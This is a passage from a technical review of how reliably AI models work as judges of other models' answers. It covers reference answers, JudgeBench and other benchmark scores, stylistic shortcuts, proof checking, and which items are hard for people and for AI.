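| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Every pair had one correct and one wrong answer, so the mix of answers cannot explain the difference. Giving the judges a human reference removed most of the difference. The judges and pairs stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the reference.

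The researchers also edited the human references to make their final answers wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. References taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, about the same as having none. Plausible wrong answers lowered kappa more than irrelevant ones, as one would expect if judges compare the work with whatever answer they have. In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

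This is stronger evidence than the 39.1% figure because Krumdick and colleagues changed the reference themselves. It also concerns whether a particular judge can solve a particular question, rather than how difficult the task is in general. A developer can infer little from a judge's success on easy questions about how it will do on questions it cannot solve, unless the judge has a correct answer to compare with.

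A model can write the reference answer if people confirm that it is correct. Confirmed references from GPT-4o gave a kappa of 0.61, which is not clearly different from the 0.69 for human references. One confirmed reference can be used to grade any number of answers to the same question, so this takes much less work than grading every answer by hand. Skipping the confirmation is risky. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4 for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

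### Mistakes by stronger authors

Difficulty had no clear effect on how often judges caught wrong answers, but the model that wrote the answer had a large effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the answer-writing models only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model failing on harder problems does not explain the difference. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the judge and may make similar mistakes, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

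In one example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added them all, including the odd sums, and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o made a less visible mistake. It left out the case where both people pick 2, and the rest of its calculation was consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's argument and accepted the answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging the weaker model.

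Judges must therefore do more than compare answers. To accept 83% of wrong solutions through comparison alone, a judge would have to reach the same wrong answer as the author 83% of the time. More likely, the judge sometimes follows the author's argument without working out its own. To see what made weak authors' mistakes easier to catch, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers. Stronger authors made fewer of these mistakes.

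Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. If the key is wrong on 1% of problems, and a strong model solves those problems correctly, its answers to them will be marked wrong. If 4% of the model's answers are marked wrong in total, a quarter of those "mistakes" are actually correct, and a judge that rightly accepts them is scored as wrong. A weak model makes many more real mistakes, so errors in the key would affect the judge's score less. Faulty keys could account for part of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, but probably not most of it.

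Stephan and colleagues had found a related pattern in pairs of answers where only one was correct. When the correct answer came from the model that was more accurate overall, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes approached 100%. When it came from the weaker model, judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The researchers suspected that judges respond to the way stronger models write, and they could predict 70–75% of verdicts from simple features of style, such as the sequence of nouns and verbs. But style also helps identify which model wrote an answer, and the stronger model is usually right, so these predictions do not prove that style caused the verdicts. A problem too hard for the stronger model may also be too hard for the judge, which would then make the same mistake.

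Whatever the cause, the effect can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve half the problems in a test, and a judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. If the judge's true negative rate is 0.68 for the first model and 0.17 for the second, it will accept about 64% of the first model's answers and 89% of the second's. The models will appear to be 25 points apart despite being equally accurate. Youden's J cannot predict this distortion, since the judge's true negative rate differs between the models.

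When one model is better, the same bias can help a judge identify it. Stephan and colleagues found that judges reliably picked out the model that was better on average, but could not reliably improve results by choosing between individual answers. Having the judge model solve the problem too, then taking a majority vote of the three answers, worked better.

### Whether a better solver is a better judge

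If judges check answers by solving the problems themselves, models that solve more problems should judge better. This was true in each of the three areas Zhou and colleagues studied, when averaged over all problems, and other researchers had reported a similar link on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers. But the link changed with problem difficulty.

| Average pass rate of the problems | How balanced accuracy changed as the judge's own solving ability rose |
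|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics it rose at first, then levelled off near 0.65. In the other two areas it stayed flat. |
| 40–50% (medium) | It rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| 80–90% (easy) | It rose steadily until the judge solved about 90% of the problems, then sharply. |

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 has a Youden's J (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) of only 0.30. Even if those rates were the same for every model, a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 3 points.

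The plateau may not be permanent. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet as judges both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable judging requires a high level of solving ability, which none of their models had reached on such problems. If they are right, a much stronger model could rise above the plateau, but small improvements below that level would bring little benefit.

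Solving ability is also a poor guide to judging ability on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the mathematics problems with an average pass rate above 90%, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues think that other skills matter, such as noticing a subtle mistake in someone else's argument, as in the example with the primes. A developer who chose a judge by its solving score on these problems would miss this difference.

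The same limits appeared when the researchers used judges as filters, discarding every answer the judge rejected and measuring the share of remaining answers that were correct. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger of two Gemma 2 models began 10.3 points ahead of the smaller one. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the lead to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught many of the smaller model's mistakes. For the strongest answer-writing models and the hardest problems, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

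### Reasoning models and newer judges

Most of the judges in this experiment wrote fairly short explanations, but Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode, which work through a problem at length before answering. As with the other judges, their true positive rates rose as problems became easier, but their true negative rates rose too. They were therefore more likely both to reject correct answers and to accept wrong ones on hard problems. Both were still worse at catching the mistakes of stronger authors, although the decline appears milder than for the other judges.

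Developers increasingly use reasoning models as judges, and the finding that difficulty leaves the true negative rate unchanged may not apply to these models. A good record of catching mistakes on easy problems is therefore weaker evidence that they will catch mistakes on hard ones. But two models from one family are too few to show how general the change is.

All the judges in these experiments are models from 2025 or earlier. Krumdick and colleagues revised their work in April 2026 but kept the same models, because adding new ones would have required experts to grade another set of answers. Current models can solve many problems that these judges could not, and they probably reject fewer correct solutions to those problems, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The link between a model's ability to solve a problem and its ability to judge answers to it may still hold, but testing this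 on current judges requires problems that they still cannot solve.

### What an answer key leaves out

Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any field in which correctness can be reliably defined and checked. But some tasks in those fields are easier to check than to solve. For example, a judge's accuracy on completed Sudoku grids might hardly fall as the puzzles got harder. The judges in these experiments often didn't benefit from checking being easier, because they checked an answer by solving the problem again.

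Judgement tasks fit this design less well, because they have no answer key from which to calculate a pass rate or either of the judge's error rates. Even the finance questions, which experts wrote to have clear answers, were not always easy to grade. Across all 200 questions, the three graders were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues excluded another 14% because the graders reached no consensus or were mostly unsure, so they left out the answers most like those in a judgement task.

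On such tasks, a judge that compares the work with its own answer could also reject a good reply simply because it would have written a different one. Two good replies to a person in distress, for example, may have little in common. Giving the judge an expert's reply as the reference would not solve this where experts disagree.

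## Benchmarks of judges: whether scores and rankings carry over

Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of problems within each subject. With benchmarks of judges, researchers can instead compare the same judges across many kinds of task. Most of these benchmarks contain paired answers with a reference label for the better one. The label may come from an answer key, a person's vote or another AI system, and its source can affect a judge's score as much as the difficulty of the task does.

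### How JudgeBench makes difficult pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, wanted a test that did not depend on the preferences of crowdworkers, who may favour the longer or more plausible answer when correctness is hard to check. They built it from questions with known answers:

1. They collected college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming-contest problems.
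2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the rest, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.
4. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers again, and they removed any on which it disagreed with the automatic checker. These turned out to be correct solutions in an unexpected format.

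This left 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge gains little from recognising a model's style. The researchers reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will struggle to tell its own right and wrong answers apart. To test this, they made 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of its own.

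Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. It scored a point only if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a better one, which Tan and colleagues describe as only slightly above random guessing. That description assumes a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order is swapped, which would score 50%, whereas a judge that guessed separately for each order would score only 25%. The strict scoring rule helps explain how some judges scored far below 50%, including one at 13%.

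Four models also solved the questions themselves, and each model's overall accuracy at solving was within 7 percentage points of its accuracy at judging. The two accuracies matched less closely within subjects. Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but judged 64% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly.

### From 57% to above 90%

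Newer models have surpassed GPT-4o's result. A later version of the same paper reports 80.9% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 17 datasets, including JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3 scored 93.5%, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and Gemma-4-26B 89.6%, and three other models scored 88.3%. Even Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 81.2%.

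These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Cao and colleagues asked for each overall verdict in only one order. If Kimi-K3 is right on 93.5% of pairs in each order, it must be right in both orders on at least 87%, even if its mistakes in the two orders never fall on the same pair. It would therefore still beat o3-mini if a judge had to be right in both orders. The test set had only 154 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The researchers had also screened the pairs using Qwen3.5-27B's judgments.

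Some of the improvement could also come from models having seen the questions in training. Tan and colleagues suspected this had happened with an older benchmark, RewardBench, where the best model reached 97% on the mathematics and programming pairs. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so models may have seen its questions too.

### The same judges on other datasets

The tables in *JudgeProfile* give two accuracies for each judge on each dataset. The first is the share of test pairs on which the judge's own overall verdict matches the reference label.

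The second comes from a formula. For each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and length, the judge said which answer had more of it. It did this in both orders, and the researchers recorded +1 for answer A, −1 for answer B, or 0 if the judge was unclear or changed its mind. They then fitted

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

where each d is one of those comparisons, each w is the attribute's weight, and b is a constant. They fitted the weights to the reference labels on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The second accuracy therefore shows how well the dataset's labels can be predicted from the judge's comparisons. Only the first shows how the judge does on its own, so the table below uses the first.

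| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | UltraFeedback | Arena-Expert | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 83.6% | 94.4% | 78.6% | 59.0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 80.1% | 93.5% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 89.6% | 78.3% | 88.9% | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 81.5% | 94.0% | 79.0% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 64.7% | 89.6% | 73.4% | 59.2% | 33.7% |
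| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 62.6% | 89.4% | 77.0% | 61.9% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% | 29.7% | 82.1% | 74.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Mean of all 21 | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% |

JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 use labels set by their makers. An AI system supplied the labels for UltraFeedback. Arena-Expert records people's votes between two answers to expert-level prompts on LMArena, a public site for comparing models. The summaries come from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues.

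The level of accuracy does not carry over from UltraFeedback to JudgeBench. The average judge scored about the same on both, but this hides large differences between judges. Gemma-4-26B and Llama-4-Scout were less than a point apart on UltraFeedback and 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Excluding the three weakest judges, the remaining 18 scored between 69% and 80% on UltraFeedback but between 58% and 94% on JudgeBench. A developer could not tell from a score of 76% on UltraFeedback alone whether a judge would be excellent or poor on JudgeBench.

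Judges sometimes score higher on the harder task. Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5% of the JudgeBench pairs but matched only 72.9% of the labels on short summaries. The lower score probably reflects inconsistent labels more than poor judging, since labellers in the original experiment agreed with each other only 72% of the time on the training pairs. Qwen3.5-4B did far worse on summaries, at 33.7%. A score that far below 50% may mean that many of its verdicts were in an unreadable format, which the researchers counted as errors.

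### Whether the ranking carries over

Judges' rankings carry over between datasets better than their scores do. The table below gives Spearman rank correlations with JudgeBench, where 1 means the judges rank in the same order on both datasets and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlations were calculated for this report from the published accuracies, and the intervals are rough.

| Dataset | All 21 judges | Rough 95% interval | The ten judges above 80% on JudgeBench |
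|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 0.49 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.87 | 0.66 to 0.95 | 0.60 |
| RM-Bench | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Arena-Expert | 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.88 | 0.09 |

Across all 21 judges, every correlation is clearly positive, but much of the correlation comes from a few very small models that did badly on everything. Among the ten strongest judges, the ones a developer would choose between, the correlations are mostly lower, and with so few judges they are also very uncertain. The 0.09 for Arena-Expert is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.7.

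A single judge can also change the result. Kimi-K3 came first on JudgeBench but tied for fifteenth on Arena-Expert. Without it, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises from 0.69 to 0.82 for the full list and from 0.09 to 0.50 for the strongest judges. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the judges were independent, though eight of the 21 come from the Qwen family.

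The rankings are also noisy because many judges have similar accuracy. Nine of the ten strongest judges scored between 59.0% and 63.7% on Arena-Expert, where the margin of error for one judge is about 4.5 points, so a different sample of pairs could change most of their order. These results support using an easy benchmark to rule out weak judges, but give little reason to trust it for choosing among good ones.

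### Whether expert preferences are hard or noisy

Kimi-K3's 59.0% on Arena-Expert might mean that judges fail on expert-level work. It might also mean that the votes are a poor guide to which answer is better, since voters can make mistakes or prefer a particular style.

Noisy votes can make a good judge look mediocre. Suppose a judge finds the better answer with probability a, and a voter independently chooses it with probability q. The judge will match the vote with probability

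aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If 65% of the votes are correct (q = 0.65), a judge that is right 90% of the time will match 62% of them, and one that is right 70% of the time will match 56%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy appears as a 6-point gap in scores. But a judge that is right only 62% of the time would also score 62% if every vote were correct, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the judge or the votes are wrong.

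Cao and colleagues also report results for ordinary prompts on the same site. The average judge scored 60.4% on these and 59.6% on the expert-level prompts. For the ten judges that did best on JudgeBench, the averages were 63.1% and 62.3%. The level of the prompts made little difference, which suggests that the use of votes accounts for much of the gap between Arena-Expert and JudgeBench. The comparison is imperfect, because the answers in one set may have been closer in quality than those in the other.

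A second clue comes from learning the weights from the voters' own choices. This should have improved accuracy if the judges noticed the same qualities as the voters but weighted them differently. It raised average accuracy by 16.5 points on human votes from MT-Bench, but by only 0.6 points on Arena-Expert, where 19 of the 21 judges ended up between 57% and 64%. The small gain on Arena-Expert is consistent with largely unpredictable votes. It could also happen if the judges could not recognise what made an answer better, since no choice of weights would then help.

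Some evidence supports that second possibility. Across all the datasets, when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Some of their disagreements were therefore about facts, and in those cases at least one judge was presumably wrong.

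People disagree on such pairs too. Seven raters compared the answers in 21 cases that the researchers had picked by hand because the AI judges were divided on them. On average, two raters agreed on the winner only 57.6% of the time. At that rate, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen rater in only about 58% to 70% of the cases. The judges' scores on Arena-Expert are in a similar range, but the raters did not assess Arena-Expert as a whole.

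The low scores are therefore weak evidence that judges fail on expert work, and no evidence that judges succeed on it. Several independent votes on each pair from people qualified in the subject would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### High scores without good judgement

Labels from an answer key avoid this kind of noise, but a judge may be able to predict them without checking the work. RM-Bench normally compares correct and incorrect answers in several combinations of style. Cao and colleagues used only one combination, in which the correct answer was plain and the incorrect one was longer and more elaborately formatted. The longer answer was correct in 3.8% of the pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would score about 96%. The best two judges each scored only 83.6% on their own, and Mistral-Small-24B scored 29.7%, presumably because it often preferred the more elaborate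 answer.

The fitted weights raised average accuracy on RM-Bench from 65% to 94%. The researchers attribute the gain to the difference in style, which the formula could exploit, and warn that the result applies only to this combination. On JudgeBench, by contrast, weights fitted to that benchmark's own labels lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%. A fixed set of weights may be enough to recognise a consistent difference in style, but it cannot replace working through a particular question.

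*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found similar shortcuts in a set of mathematical proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The crudest rule accepted a proof only if it contained a row of three dashes and its problem did not contain the word "triangle". It was right on 65.1% of the proofs, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used dashes to separate sections. A small classifier trained on numerical representations of the text reached 75.3%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

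The labels in that set are also imperfect, with the human labellers' accuracy estimated at 90.4%. When Mahdavi and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, it matched the labels 87.7% of the time. Because that score is already close to the labellers' accuracy, there is little room above it to distinguish a better judge from one that has learned the labellers' mistakes.

To test whether a judge was checking the mathematics, the researchers built a second test from 19 difficult problems with numerical answers. It had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem and each model that wrote them, so knowing the topic or recognising the model would not help. They then trained a Qwen3-30B judge on the labelled proofs and measured its precision, the share of accepted work that was correct. With the same prompt, training raised its precision from 23% to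 54% on proofs from recent competitions, but only from 60% to 63% on the balanced solutions, which was within normal variation. They hypothesise that the judge had mainly learned to notice poor presentation, such as missing justifications, and to accept fewer proofs.

The prompt also had a large effect. Before training, the same judge's precision on the competition proofs ranged from 18% to 58% across three prompts. A developer who changes a judge's prompt for a new task therefore can't assume that its benchmark score still applies.

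### Judging proofs

Proofs are harder to judge than problems with a final answer. The statement to be proved is usually known to be true, so a judge cannot find mistakes by comparing conclusions and must check whether each step follows.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges with human labels on solutions to olympiad-level inequalities. One judge checked only final answers and was right every time. Four others each looked for one kind of flaw in the reasoning. Their accuracy was 96% for gaps in the logic, 96% for unjustified approximations, 91% for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, and 71% for errors in numerical calculation. The researchers used their development set for this test, so accuracy could be somewhat lower on new problems.

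A model's score can drop sharply when its reasoning is checked as well as its final answers. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when its solutions had to satisfy all five judges, although many more of its final answers were correct. The exact figure depends on AI judges, one of which was wrong on 29% of the test solutions, but the gap still shows that checking only final answers can miss a lot of bad reasoning.

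Mahdavi and colleagues report that leading models exceed 90% accuracy on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs graded by experts. GPT-5 was less accurate when they used it to grade 48 new attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 attempts were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven despite critical errors. It was therefore right on 41 of 48, or 85.4%, although the paper prints 87.2%.

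Every proof that GPT-5 accepted here was wrong, even though the drop from over 90% to 85.4% looks small. When correct proofs are rare, even a few false acceptances can outnumber them. The estimate is also imprecise. Seven false acceptances out of 48 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 27%, and that range would be wider if it accounted for there being only two problems.

GPT-5 still accepted flawed proofs, and neither giving it a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts helped. Krumdick and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges improved greatly when they had a correct reference answer. A reference may help less with proofs because it shows what the answer is, but not whether each step of a different argument is valid. GPT-5 was also much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, so a stronger judge can still miss a weaker model's mistakes.

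### Judges that fill in missing steps

A judge can miss an error in a proof by supplying what the proof leaves out. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of artificial logic problems. The problem included a rule that if a place was "operational" and had "dispensers", then something was "controlled". A model's solution cited the two facts and drew the conclusion but left out the rule, so the conclusion, though true, did not follow from what the solution had cited. A method based on a symbolic solver rejected the step, but other AI judges accepted it.

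That method divides the work. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and then Prover9, a program that proves theorems by fixed rules, checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Wu and colleagues compared both approaches with human verdicts:

| Method | Agreement on single steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
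| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, in thinking mode | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The solver-based method did better than the ordinary judges even though they had a reference solution and it did not. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp went from 71.5% as an ordinary judge to 95.2% when it only had to translate the steps for Prover9 to check. This suggests that its main weakness as a judge was checking the logic rather than understanding the text.

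Being able to solve these problems was also not enough to judge their proofs well. Gemini-3-Pro found at least one valid proof for 96% of the problems, but agreed with the human verdicts on only 84% of proofs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one valid proof among several attempts counted as success. Still, a judge that can already reach the conclusion itself may more easily overlook a missing step.

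Wu and colleagues call this gap-filling a systematic bias, but they give only one example and do not report how often it happens. They also show a judge making the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid step because it combined several inferences. The human verdicts came from four of the paper's authors, who may have applied the same strict standard as their solver. Another mathematician might accept a proof that left out an obvious rule. The method works only on problems that translate cleanly into formal logic, and few medical or legal arguments do.

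### What a score of 90% now means

The rise on JudgeBench suggests that judges have largely caught up on the checkable questions that were hard in 2024. Even the cautious bound of 87% for Kimi-K3 is far above GPT-4o's 56.6%, and contamination would have to be extensive to explain the whole difference.

JudgeBench is difficult only relative to the models that wrote its answers. Its makers chose questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong, and a current model can probably solve most of them. The benchmark therefore now mainly tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to questions it can solve itself, which Krumdick and colleagues found much easier than judging answers to questions it can't solve. It provides little evidence about the harder case, where developers most need to know whether to trust the judge.

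Tan and colleagues' method could be used to update the test. Researchers could have Kimi-K3 answer new questions repeatedly, pair its correct and incorrect answers, and see whether it could still tell them apart. Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers, which suggests that Kimi-K3 would score well below 93.5%. A benchmark made this way would stay difficult as models improved, as long as researchers could still find questions with reliable answer keys that the models sometimes got wrong.

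New pairs would not solve the problem found in the proof studies, because the labels would still depend on the final answer. A judge could score well by solving each question and comparing answers, without being able to find a gap in an argument. Testing that ability requires people or formal tools to check the reasoning itself. The judges in the proof studies date from 2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but their JudgeBench scores cannot show whether they do.

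## Studies of individual items: what is hard for people and what is hard for AI

A benchmark score is an average, so a developer cannot use it to tell which of a judge's verdicts to doubt. If judges fail mostly on the items people find hard, developers could use human difficulty ratings to decide which verdicts to check. In that case, the confidence filter in the RLAIF trial also removed the pairs the judge was most likely to get wrong.

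### Items that divide people

Studies of text labelling suggest that some texts are hard for both people and AI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers called a text clear if two human coders put it in the same category and ambiguous if they disagreed, then compared AI models' labels with those of a third coder. The models agreed with the third coder much less on the ambiguous texts.

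Some of that fall is inevitable, as it was with the evenly split pairs of summaries, because no judge can reliably match one person's label when people disagree. But the AI models also disagreed with each other much more on the ambiguous texts, which noise in the third coder's labels cannot explain. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the coding instructions, and less of it from mistakes by particular models.

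Two other studies found the same pattern. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on questions that divided the human annotators. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges and two people graded answers to riddles. The people disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, which was 8.4 times the rate on the answers the judges agreed on.

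The overlap is weaker for ratings of chatbot replies. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested whether an AI judge spread its probability more widely across the possible scores when people disagreed more. The correlations were weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge using a two-way scale scored 0.755 against the most common label when only two people had chosen it, and 0.80 when three or four had.

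### Separating difficulty from quality and severity

Two raters may differ on every item only because one is stricter, so raw disagreement is a crude measure of difficulty. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) removed such effects with the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries on the same scale.

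For any two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model assumes

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c is how hard it is to move up from score c. If the right-hand side is 0, the two scores are equally likely, and if it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the actual ratings most probable. This gives a high ρ to a rater who marks everything low and a low θ to a summary that everyone marks low.

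The fitted model gives an expected score for every rating. Cong and colleagues define "residual hardness" as the average distance between the actual and expected scores for one summary on one aspect. Suppose the expected scores are 3.1 for a strict rater and 4.1 for a lenient one. If the raters give 3 and 4, the hardness is 0.1. If they give 5 and 2, their average score is still 3.5, but the hardness is 2.0.

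The researchers fitted the model separately to the human and AI ratings and compared the results. The table gives rank correlations.

| Raters compared | Quality of summaries | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 people and all 17 judges | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All 8 people and the 7 largest judges | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| The 3 experts and the 7 largest judges | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The largest judges ranked the summaries much as the experts did, but items that were hard for the experts were barely more likely than others to be hard for the judges. The ordinary correlation between hardness for the two groups, across all 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect, was also low, at 0.145.

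Cong and colleagues then labeled the harder half of the combinations "hard", separately for people and for AI. Of the 3,200 combinations that were easy for people, 1,494 (47%) were hard for AI, compared with 53% of those that were hard for people. A developer who checked only the combinations that people found hard would therefore miss almost half of those that were hard for AI.

The true overlap could be larger, because each human hardness value averages only eight ratings, or three in the expert comparison, and random variation in such small averages pulls a correlation towards zero. The researchers did not report how reliable the hardness values were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

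Hardness also does not measure error. If every judge gave a bad summary the same high score on all four aspects, the model would estimate that the summary was good and that its hardness was low. The study therefore shows that AI and human ratings are unexpected on different items, but it does not directly test whether judges are wrong on the items people find hard.

### Why consistency is harder for AI and coherence for people

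The mismatch was concentrated in two of the four aspects:

| Aspect | Hard for people | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder for AI because the judge must check each claim in the summary against the article. A single wrong number or missed negation can change the correct score. The RLAIF judge that misread "lack of college graduation" made this kind of mistake. Coherence depends more on how the whole text reads, and people may apply different standards to it.

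They did not test these explanations, but one result fits the first. The numbers of digits and negations in a summary were among the most useful predictors of which consistency ratings would be easy for people and hard for AI. The low figure for coherence does not necessarily mean that AI judges assess it well, since they may share a crude standard.

The statistical model may exaggerate the problem with consistency because it gives each summary a single quality value for all four aspects. A well-written summary that misreports the article should score high on coherence and low on consistency, and the model would count this as hardness even if every rater agreed. This can also happen with human ratings, but hardness tracked disagreement between raters much more closely among people than among AI judges. Some of the hardness for AI judges must therefore come from something other than disagreement.

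The judges were also small, and larger ones may check facts better. But size made little difference within this group. The consistency gap between the seven largest judges and the experts was 26 points.

These results suggest one reason why the labelling studies found more overlap. A vague instruction is vague to both people and AI, but they may find different items hard when the difficulty lies in checking details.

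### How an average hides the ambiguous items

Judging can be easy even when the questions are very hard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified answer, and marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect. The researchers tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

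The researchers sorted the items by how many of the 60 designs gave the same verdict. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, the researchers used the majority verdict as the reference label, and they labeled the rest by hand. The table shows the results for the 20 designs with the shortest prompt.

| Items | Agreement among the 60 designs | Number of items | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
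|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 100% | 429 | 0 of 8,580 | 100% |
| Nearly agreed | 90% to under 100% | 124 | 47 of 2,480 | 98.1% |
| Ambiguous | Under 90% | 47 | 359 of 940 | 61.8% |
| All | | 600 | 406 of 12,000 | 96.6% |

The judges made 88% of their mistakes on the ambiguous items, which made up 8% of the set. There were too few of these items to affect overall accuracy much. If the judges had tossed a coin on every one, overall accuracy would still have been 95.7%.

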